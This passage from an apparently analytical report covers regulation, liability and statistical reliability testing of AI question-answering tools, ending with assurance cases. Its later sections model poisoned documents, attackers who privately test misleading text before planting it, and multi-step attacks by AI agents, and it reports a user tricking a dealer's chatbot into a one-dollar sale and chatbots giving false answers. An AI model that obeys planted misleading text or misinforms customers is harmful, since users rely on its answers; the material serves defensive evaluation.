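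The remaining criterion, which matters most for question answering, is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

### Does a quoted span allow independent review?

The FDA recommends giving the professional much more than a quoted span showing where the answer came from. The software or its labelling should describe its intended users and patients, the information it needs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and what the validation studies found. It should identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. With each recommendation, it should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or corrupted data.

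In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure can be exempt because it identifies the guidelines it used, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports missing data. In another, software ranks treatments for depression based on clinical studies. The FDA considers it a device because the user can't open the full study reports, and the software doesn't show which studies best match the patient or list the warnings on the drug labels.

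By this standard, "Give amoxicillin" with a link to a guideline's front page would fail because it omits the words "Do not" and the reference to penicillin allergy, and the nurse can't tell whether the tool checked the patient's allergies. A better display would show the whole recommendation with its heading, the guideline's date, the patient details the tool used and a warning if the allergy field was empty. With proper labelling, this display could probably meet the criterion for decisions that aren't urgent.

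The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, because there is too little time and automation bias increases under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this rule from one criterion to another without clarifying when a decision is time-critical. Choosing an antibiotic is time-critical for a patient with sepsis but usually not for one with a sore throat. A manufacturer could exclude emergencies in its labelling, but a nurse would still have the tool on screen during an emergency.

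The criterion also concerns what the software enables people to do, which may differ from what they actually do. CORA's users saw its sources and faced no emergency, yet some abandoned their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it does not specify what share of wrong recommendations users must catch.

### Clinical evidence and liability

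An exempt tool doesn't need FDA review before a hospital uses it. The recommended labelling would describe any validation studies, but the FDA doesn't check their quality. A tool that counts as a device must meet more requirements, which depend on its risk. Makers of many moderate-risk devices bring them to the US market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, which doesn't always require a clinical trial.

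In the EU, the manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the amoxicillin tool, the manufacturer would first show that the guideline's advice is medically sound for the intended patients. It would then show that the tool reliably finds and reproduces that advice. This technical part is the only one to which an F1 score could contribute. Finally, the manufacturer would show that nurses and doctors who use the tool in the intended setting get clinically useful results.

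The rules mention attacks mainly for tools regulated as medical devices. The FDA's guidance on decision support covers missing, corrupted and unexpected data but not text intended to mislead. A separate FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, lists data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model. It covers applications to market devices, so the makers of exempt tools have less reason to follow it. The EU's device rules require protection against unauthorised access, but an attacker can publish a false page without such access, and a search step may later fetch it. Article 15 of the AI Act will fill part of that gap for high-risk devices.

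If a patient is injured, the hospital or clinician may be liable for negligence, and the manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if another person contributed to the injury, for example by exploiting a security weakness. This is one of the few liability rules clearly written with a hostile third party in mind. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury and certain other losses, but a company couldn't use it to recover losses from missing a contract deadline.

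### Who answers for a chatbot's promise?

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which correctly stated that passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew at the normal fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to give him the reduction.

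In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

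The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was false, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada. The tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check that page, because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

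The decision doesn't bind other courts. Because Air Canada provided no evidence of how its chatbot worked, the decision also didn't settle whether thorough testing would have shown reasonable care. A company in the same position would be wise to keep its test results, though they might not help against a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness.

Under EU consumer law, giving false information to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2015 case involving the cable company UPC. A Hungarian customer had asked when his paid period ended so that he could cancel without paying twice, and UPC gave him the wrong date. It didn't matter that the company had made an honest mistake or that the customer could have found the correct date himself. The same reasoning fits a chatbot that wrongly tells one customer that a sale item is refundable,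 although the case did not involve AI.

Two later decisions also held companies responsible for automated statements, although neither claimant was a customer who had relied on a promise. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The court held that the operator could not blame an automated process it had chosen to use. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of a campaign group.

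None of these cases involved a deliberate attempt to mislead the software, but in December 2023 a user manipulated a US car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a large car for one dollar. No court ruled on it, but a claim would probably have failed because the user could not reasonably have relied on a promise he had tricked the chatbot into making.

An innocent customer is in a stronger position. Suppose someone writes in a product review that the shop accepts all returns for a year, and the shop's refund assistant repeats this to other customers. Those customers don't know where the answer came from, and the shop chose to let its assistant read reviews. A tribunal following *Moffatt* might ask whether the shop took reasonable care to prevent the error. Under the reasoning in the UPC case, the shop's lack of intent would be no defence.

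### Regulators and the duty to disclose AI

A refund assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act, because the European Commission treats the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive and refunds aren't on it. If a shop also used the assistant to decide whether to give individual customers credit, that function would normally be high-risk.

The assistant does fall under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* lists chatbots, virtual assistants and automated customer service among the uses most affected. Providers of generative systems must also mark their output in a machine-readable way. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.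 A span model that only copies the shop's own text probably doesn't need to mark it, but customers must still be told that they are chatting with AI.

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI may make them more careful, but it does not show them which answers are wrong. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes that a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. Under the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on Article 50, labelling a deepfake does not legalise unlawful content such as misleading advertising. By the same logic, a notice that the assistant is AI should not excuse a false statement about refunds.

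The guidelines list deception and manipulation among the risks that disclosure should reduce, but these are risks to people who encounter AI content. The disclosure duty doesn't require a shop to protect its assistant from false or manipulative text. Consumer regulators can still act on the results. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself whether a company broke consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

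No regulator has to approve a refund assistant's accuracy before it goes online, but a seller that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, because the company had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. A chatbot company could face a similar complaint if it tested only clearly worded questions about standard refunds and advertised the result for all customer questions.

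### The three uses compared

The table separates courts from law firms because the AI Act treats them differently.

| | Courts | Law firms | Medicine | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk under the AI Act?** | Likely if the tool interprets facts or law; generally not if it only searches | No, if intended only for lawyers and their clients | Yes, if it is an AI device that needs a notified body | Usually not |
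| **Who must check the answer?** | The judge, with oversight features that the provider builds in | The lawyer, to a degree that depends on the tool and task | The clinician; the US exemption requires a chance to review the basis | No specific duty on staff; *Moffatt* did not expect the customer to check |
| **What evidence before use?** | Tests against limits that the provider sets, from December 2027 | No fixed test; the lawyer must understand the tool's limits | Clinical evaluation for EU devices; depends on risk for US devices; no FDA review if exempt | No approval; advertised accuracy needs evidence |
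| **Who pays for an error?** | Often the losing party, unless an appeal corrects it | Usually the firm or its insurer | The hospital, clinician or manufacturer, depending on fault or defect | Usually the company |
| **Do the rules mention deliberately misleading input?** | Yes, in Article 15 for high-risk tools | Not in ABA Opinion 512 | Yes for high-risk EU devices and in an FDA draft; not in the US exemption guidance | Not in the disclosure duty |

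## How much testing shows that a system is reliable enough?

The rules for law firms, medical software and shops set no maximum error rate, so whoever buys or builds a question answering system has to choose one and test whether the system meets it. Suppose a company wants fewer than one undetected error per 1,000 questions when its contracts managers ask about deadlines in its supply contracts. Testing can support or refute a claim that a system meets this target because, unlike "98% accuracy", the target specifies the users and the kind of question as well as a number.

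Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that any claim about a model's reliability needs this much detail, because two groups can use the same model and see very different error rates. The company's claim is also about undetected errors, so the test has to include the search step, the filters and the manager who reads the answer. A question the system declines or a wrong answer the manager rejects does not count as an undetected error.

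### From the claim to a number of questions

Let $p$ be the probability that a question leads to an undetected error. If the questions are independent, the probability of getting through $n$ of them without such an error is $(1-p)^n$. The company wants a test that an unacceptable system would rarely pass, and by convention "rarely" means at most 5% of the time. An error-free test therefore rules out every $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 0.05. That leaves an upper bound of

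$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Solving for $n$ gives the size of the test.

| Claimed limit on undetected errors | Error-free questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Statisticians call $p_U$ a 95% upper confidence bound. A system with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-question test only one time in twenty. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

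Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, preferred a calculation that includes what the assessor believed before testing. They found that if the assessor starts with no information and a program runs for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again before its first failure. By this calculation, a contract tool that has answered 3,000 questions without error has about a 50% chance of making at least one undetected error in the next 3,000.

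Published tests of language models are often too small to show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a system translated written requirements into a formal modelling language and eventually succeeded in all 604 cases. That supports a failure rate below about 0.5%, and only for the mix of cases tested. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs without a failure give only an upper limit on the failure rate, not the rate itself. Measuring the actual rates in its main example took a few hundred thousand runs.

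### When the test finds an error

Suppose one of 3,000 test questions leads to an undetected error. The observed rate is only one in 3,000, but the upper bound rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, so the test no longer supports the claim. The bound is now the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

where the first term is the probability of no errors and the second is the probability of exactly one. A company that wants to tolerate an error or two needs a longer test. The last column below gives the chance that a system with a true rate of one in 2,000, twice as good as the claim requires, passes each version.

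| Errors allowed | Questions needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |

The shortest test is therefore a gamble for the supplier, since it rejects this perfectly acceptable system 78% of the time.

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 questions but extends the test to 4,740 after seeing one error, a system exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a study of error-free audits of AI agents, that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calculation. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) takes a more careful approach, with 299 tests fixed in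 advance for a limit of 1%. Its follow-up sample had 473 tests, enough to tolerate one failure.

The same reasoning applies to the gap between the observed rate and the bound when error rates are higher. Zhao gives the invented example of a company that will accept an assistant for billing disputes only if the upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.9%, so the company can't accept the assistant yet. The assistant may still be reliable enough. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the bound would fall below 2.5% after about 1,400 independent conversations.

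### Testing the tool and the reviewer separately

The company could apparently support its claim with 404 tests instead of 2,995. If the tool gives a wrong answer to fewer than 1% of questions, and the manager catches more than 90% of wrong answers, then fewer than 0.1% of questions lead to undetected errors. To have 95% confidence in both statements together, the company could test each at 97.5% confidence. That takes 368 questions with no wrong answers from the tool and 36 planted errors, all of which the manager must catch.

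The saving depends on the manager catching the tool's real errors as often as the planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain why such assumptions tend to fail. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version will work where another fails. The versions fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are difficult for every team.

Some sentences are hard for both people and question answering systems, such as the one about the distributor's 45 days. If the manager caught only 45% of the tool's real errors, as readers in *QED* did when they saw just the highlighted answer, up to 0.55% of questions would lead to undetected errors, more than five times the limit, even though the results of both tests were perfect.

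### Drawing the questions from real use

All these calculations assume that the test questions are drawn at random from the operational profile, the mix of questions and documents that the system receives in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. By that measure, a tool that averages one undetected error per 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of answering the next 1,000 without one.

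Zhao reports that in an evaluation of this approach, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a company's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the weighted average accuracy would be about 87%, compared with about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

The profile also determines which faults matter, so a count of known faults is a poor measure of reliability. A study of large IBM programs found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten in the same period. Similarly, misreading an odd clause in one archived contract affects average reliability less than misreading the standard cancellation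 clause.

A company with an existing system can draw test questions from its logs. For a new system, it might run a trial in which managers ask their usual questions but don't act on the answers. The test should keep the original wording of the questions. According to Zhao, one study found that a model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, so tidying the questions could make the results misleading.

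Random sampling spends most of its effort on easy questions. Testers can instead pick difficult ones more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 5% of real questions concern contracts that set separate deadlines for distributors. The company tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 others, and finds ten undetected errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw rate is 0.55%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives

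$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 0.1\% = 0.145\%$$

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling to measure failure rates of a few hundredths of a percent. On one type of maths problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. Such low rates are easier to measure for maths problems, because a program can generate and mark them in large numbers. Zhao notes that weighting can't make up for questions that the test leaves out. For example, if no test question concerns a distributor, the results give no information about distributor contracts.

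### Questions that fail together

Three thousand questions may provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. Suppose the questions come from 30 contracts, with 100 questions about each. If a contract's unusual layout causes one wrong answer, it may cause wrong answers to every question about that contract. In the extreme case, where the system answers either all of a contract's questions correctly or none of them, the company has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

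*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* avoids this problem by counting whole texts instead of single events. Each text describes about 43,700 events, and the model passes only if it reads every one correctly. Errors within a text may depend on each other, but the texts are independent. A company could count a contract as passed only if the system answers every question about it safely. It would then need 299 contracts to show that fewer than 1% contain an undetected error on those questions.

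Rearranging the questions doesn't make up for having too few contracts. If the company has only 30, it can test the system thoroughly on all of them and make a claim about those 30, but it can't say much about how the system will handle the next contract a supplier sends.

### Correct reference answers

The person who marks the test can make the same mistakes as the manager, so they should read the whole contract before seeing the system's answer. If markers overlook half of the undetected errors, 3,000 apparently error-free questions support a limit of one in 500 rather than one in 1,000.

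Wrong reference answers can also make a good system fail a test. If 1% of them are wrong, a flawless system will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 questions. A second expert should check every output that disagrees with its reference answer, and also a sample of those that agree, because a wrong output can match a wrong reference answer.

Automatic marking is faster but risky at such low error rates, because F1 can give credit to an answer with the wrong deadline. Zhao says that language models used as judges may favour long answers or their own output, and recommends checking them against expert-marked cases and including the models' error rate in the final bound.

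### After an update

The results apply only to the version the company tested. According to Zhao, that version includes the model, its instructions, the search step, the filters and the routing of requests. A company that rents its model may not control all of these. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

The old model's results don't prove that a new model is better, though it may well be. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure.

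The company can at least reuse some of its earlier marking. If the new model gives the same answer to an old question, and the documents behind that answer are unchanged, the earlier mark still applies. But if developers used the old questions to find and correct mistakes, the new model's score on them is likely to overstate its reliability, and the company needs fresh questions from the same operational profile.

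The old test contains no questions about new documents. Suppose new contracts account for 2% of questions. In the worst case, all the answers about them are wrong and nobody notices, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 2.1%. If the company then tests 299 independent questions spread across the new contracts and finds no errors, the bound falls to about 0.12%. The company should also repeat the old questions, because the search step may now fetch a new contract instead of the right one.

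### Error rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the limits of this method long before language models. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

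Finding and removing faults improves a program less with each repair, because the most frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that a command and control system's estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had risen less than fourfold, but total testing time had risen almost twelvefold.

Reliability is easier to test in question answering than in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A contract tool that gets fifty questions a day could answer 3,000 test questions within hours. The company's requirement of one error per 1,000 questions is also far weaker than the aircraft's. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring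 software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

The difficulty is marking the answers. Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than running the program. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes 250 hours of marking. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. For one in a million, it would take that person roughly 150 years.

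Few organisations could therefore show by testing alone that such a system makes less than one undetected error per 10,000 questions. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines in the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The industry relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability it needed.

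A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for a refund assistant that many customers use. At that rate, a chain whose assistant answers 50,000 questions a day would mislead about five customers daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make improbable failures eventually certain. Methods exist for studying rare failures without waiting for them to happen, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

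### Adding small variations to each test

Another approach tries to learn more from each test case by also testing inputs close to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divided the possible inputs to a neural network into small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimated how often inputs from it occur in use, $\text{Op}_i$, and what share of them the network gets wrong, $\lambda_i$. The overall error rate is then

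$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

For the contract tool, a cell could be one question in all its reasonable wordings. Suppose 90% of questions are about plain notice periods and fail in 0.1% of wordings, while the other 10% are about distributor deadlines and fail in 3%. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.30%, or 0.39%, mostly from the less common questions about distributor deadlines.

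The researchers tested the method on artificial data and two standard image collections. On handwritten digits, the ordinary test error was 2.4% and the method's estimate was 3.7%. On small colour photographs, the figures were 8.5% and 23.4%. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore overstate reliability when a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. The image estimates are rough, however, because the researchers evaluated only the most common cells and did not calculate confidence bounds.

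The method doesn't transfer easily to text. It relies on the observation that pictures of different things differ by at least some minimum distance, so all pictures within a small enough cell have the same correct label. Contracts with different meanings can differ by a single character, as "30 days" and "90 days" do. Zhao's 2026 paper proposes instead collecting different wordings of the same question and estimating how often people use each. According to the paper, nobody has yet validated the whole approach.

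The image method also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, but an attacker will search the cell for the one input that the system gets wrong.

### What an attacker does to the error rate

Let $\pi$ be the share of questions for which the system receives an adversarial input. For the other questions, let $e$ be the share of wrong answers and $d$ the share of those that the checks catch. For the attacked questions, let $s$ be the share of attacks that produce a wrong answer and $a$ the share of those that the checks catch. The rate of undetected errors is

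$$U = (1-\pi)\,e\,(1-d) + \pi\,s\,(1-a)$$

Suppose $e$ is 2%, $d$ is 90%, $s$ is 40% and $a$ is 50%. These figures are invented, but their order is realistic because an attacker has reason to choose errors that are hard to notice.

| Share of questions attacked ($\pi$) | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 0.4% |
| 10% | about 2.2% |
| 100%, as for a document that is always attacked | 20% |

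Attacks on only one question in a hundred ($\pi$ = 1%) double the error rate. Improving the system's accuracy on ordinary questions does little to prevent this. Even if developers removed every ordinary error, the attacks would still cause an error rate of 0.2%.

An average over all users can also hide who is at risk. Suppose a company has 100 contracts that attract equal numbers of questions, and someone has tampered with one of them. The average rate of undetected wrong answers is about 0.4%, but the manager responsible for the tampered contract gets an undetected wrong answer to one question in five.

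A random test measures $U$ at the value $\pi$ had during the test, which may well have been zero. The attacker chooses $\pi$ afterwards, so no number of test questions can bound it. Testing 30,000 questions instead of 3,000 only gives a more precise estimate of the first term. Zhao accepts that the effect of adaptive attackers need not follow the operational profile, and calls for a separate argument about security.

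The operator can limit $\pi$ by restricting who may add documents, but the limit holds only as long as nobody gets around the restrictions. Without such a limit, the operator has to plan for the worst value of $\pi$. Because $U$ is linear in $\pi$, its maximum is the larger of $e(1-d)$ and $s(1-a)$. Both have to be below 0.1% to keep $U$ below 0.1% whatever the attacker does. With $s$ at 40%, the checks would have to catch more than 99.75% of successful attacks.

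The attacker partly controls even $s$. Someone with access to the same product can test texts in private and plant only one that worked. If each version of a text has an independent 40% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will work. The company sees only the successful version, so an estimate of $s$ from single attempts that weren't tested beforehand would be much too low.

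### What adversarial tests can establish

Adversarial tests are better at finding faults than at estimating how often users will encounter them. Zhao calls the first purpose debug testing and the second acceptance testing. One successful attack disproves a claim that the system resists attacks of that kind and gives developers something specific to correct, but it doesn't show how often such attacks will occur.

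A test can also measure $s(1-a)$, the rate of undetected errors, for a stated attack. If a tester generates 299 independent attacks by a fixed method and none leads to an undetected error, the rate of undetected errors for that method against that version of the system is below 1% with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't extend to other methods. The measured success rate against TriShieldRAG was 1% for the fixed attack and 62% for the adapted one. If checks caught half of the resulting errors, the rate of undetected errors for a document that is always attacked would be 0.5% with the fixed attack and 31% with the adapted one.

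The risk also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can make that many attempts if a system lets strangers add unlimited documents or ask a chatbot thousands of questions.

An attack on a document collection may also have several steps. The attacker's text has to enter the collection, come up in a search, pass the filter and mislead the model. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse a similar chain for AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks. In one example, the agent fails each of four steps in all ten tests, and they ask how many attempts it can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

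How much testing is enough depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the first step, the test results cover at least 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only 10. An attacker who already has text in a document collection and can keep editing it is closer to the second case. The calculation also requires that the chance of success at each step never rises above the tested value, even after many failures; a low average isn't enough. An attacker who learns from each rejection could easily break that condition.

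Sometimes a proof, such as RobustRAG's certificate, can replace sampling within its stated limits. Where no such proof exists, the company has to state its threat model: who might attack, what they know, what they can change and how many attempts they have. The result of an adversarial test then applies only to that attacker. This may be sufficient for a hospital where only staff can edit the guidelines, but a company that reads contracts drafted by its suppliers has to include those suppliers among the attackers.

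Adversarial results can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed. The value of $e$ stays about the same as long as the system, its documents and its users do, but $s$ can rise as soon as someone publishes a better attack. A company therefore needs to repeat these tests when new attacks appear as well as after its own updates.

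## How does one decide whether a system is fit for a use?

Suppose a company wants a tool that answers questions about its contracts, and has measured how often the tool gets ordinary questions wrong, how often managers catch its errors and how often a few attacks succeed. To decide whether managers may rely on the tool for cancellation deadlines, the company must also consider facts that no test measures, such as who drafted the contracts and whether it can undo a mistake. An assurance case combines the test results and these facts in one written argument that other people can check.

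### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing followed after disasters of their own. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it.

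The argument has one top-level claim, which names the system, the use and the limit. For the contract tool, it could be: "When managers use this tool to find deadlines in our supply contracts, fewer than one question in 1,000 leads to an undetected error." The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or a document to support.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
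|---|---|---|
| The tool searches the contract in force | A comparison of the collection with the signed contracts | A signed amendment exists only in someone's email |
| It usually picks the right clause | A test on randomly chosen real questions | Few of the test contracts set separate deadlines for distributors |
| Misleading clauses don't push errors above the limit | Attacks by a stated kind of attacker | The supplier knows which tool the company uses |
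| Managers catch enough of the remaining errors | Planted errors | Managers read less carefully after months of right answers |
| All this stays true after launch | Regular audits and new tests | The provider changes the model without telling anyone |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for the part of the case that concerns the trained model. The method starts with what the model must do to keep the whole system safe, before anyone chooses a metric, and then turns this into a testable requirement. In a driving example, the car must identify pedestrians in their correct position. The testable requirement is that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

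For the contract tool, the requirement "a manager must not miss a deadline because of the tool" could become "every answer shows the party, the period and the event that starts the period". This is much stricter than F1, under which an answer with the wrong deadline can still receive credit. The later stages of the method cover data, training, checking the trained model, and deployment.

AMLAS concentrates on models trained on labelled examples, so it suits a span model better than a retrieval-augmented assistant. Habli and colleagues suggest that developers could justify using retrieval in the argument about the model's specific purpose. AMLAS also takes the safety requirements as given and relies on the safety case for the whole system to show that they are right. A span model could therefore meet every requirement and still quote a contract that the parties have replaced.

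Engineers call the doubts in the right-hand column defeaters. In the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, a team gathers evidence on each one. The team can drop a doubt if the evidence refutes it, but has to change the system or the argument if the evidence supports it. The case is unfinished until the team has either refuted each doubt or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. Suppose the company finds that only three of its 200 test contracts set separate deadlines for distributors. It can test more contracts of this kind or narrow the top claim to exclude them.

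*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reason for each doubt, its severity and the assumptions behind the team's judgement, especially when the team dismisses the doubt. The company might dismiss the doubt about suppliers because no supplier knows which tool it uses. If the provider later names the company in an advertisement, the team can see from its notes that this assumption no longer holds and that it must reconsider the doubt.

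A well-written safety case can describe an unsafe system. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the Royal Air Force's 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which highlighted how safety cases can turn into paperwork. They also report critics' objection that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate, and say that industries adopt them mainly because they look sensible. A reader of a finished case can at least ask which doubts led the team to change the system. If none did, the team probably wrote the case to justify a decision it had already made.

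### A published case for a language system

*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) builds a safety case for a voice assistant, given the pseudonym "Hinata", that phones patients of several NHS trusts after cataract surgery. Hinata asks about five symptoms, including severe pain and flashing lights, and decides whether the patient should return to the hospital. It classifies patients' replies and doesn't answer questions from documents, but one could build the same kind of safety case for a question answering system.

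The top claim is that Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up within a defined clinical pathway. Aftab divides it into claims about four hazards, which are missed referrals, unnecessary referrals, late referrals, and confusing one patient with another. The argument about missed referrals covers each stage of the call, from recognising speech to replying. The model that interprets the patient's words must reach 90% accuracy overall and recognise at least 90% of replies in the most important categories.

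That limit would be alarming on its own, since the model could miss one in ten reports of a serious symptom. Aftab acknowledges that the limit doesn't eliminate missed referrals and relies on further safeguards. Hinata asks the patient to confirm, and a clinical supervisor reviews calls that don't go as expected, for example because the model's confidence was low. If the model misunderstands a patient but its confidence is high, the call might therefore never reach the supervisor.

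The argument also treats the stages of the call as functionally independent. A company that used the same structure for a contract tool would need evidence about errors that get past several stages together, as the distributor's 45-day sentence can.

One technical and two clinical stakeholders assessed Aftab's work in interviews of about 40 and 30 minutes. They found the hazards realistic and the case useful for communication, which is encouraging but doesn't show that patients are safer.

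A full case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published case for a car's emergency braking component, reports that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The level of detail should match the risk, so a shop could probably justify a refund assistant in a few pages.

### Who could write the misleading text?

The threat model determines which doubts the case for using a system must address. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what the attacker wants, knows and can change, whether the attacker moves before or after the defender, and whether the attacker can try again. They also distinguish attackers who need one specific error from those who would accept any error. For example, a supplier gains only if the tool gives a deadline that is too late, whereas a prankster on a shop's website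 may enjoy any silly answer.

A decision about use also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm and whether anyone would notice it.

| Text the system reads | Who can write it | What they could gain | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract drafted by the supplier | The supplier | A customer who cancels too late | Usually not | The manager, after the deadline |
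| Locked hospital guideline | A few named staff | Very little | Not always | Staff, perhaps after a patient reacts |
| Patients' messages and web pages | Patients, or anyone online | A particular drug, sales or attention | Not always | Staff, perhaps after a patient reacts |
| The shop's own help pages | Shop staff | Very little | Yes, if the shop pays | A customer whose refund the shop refuses |
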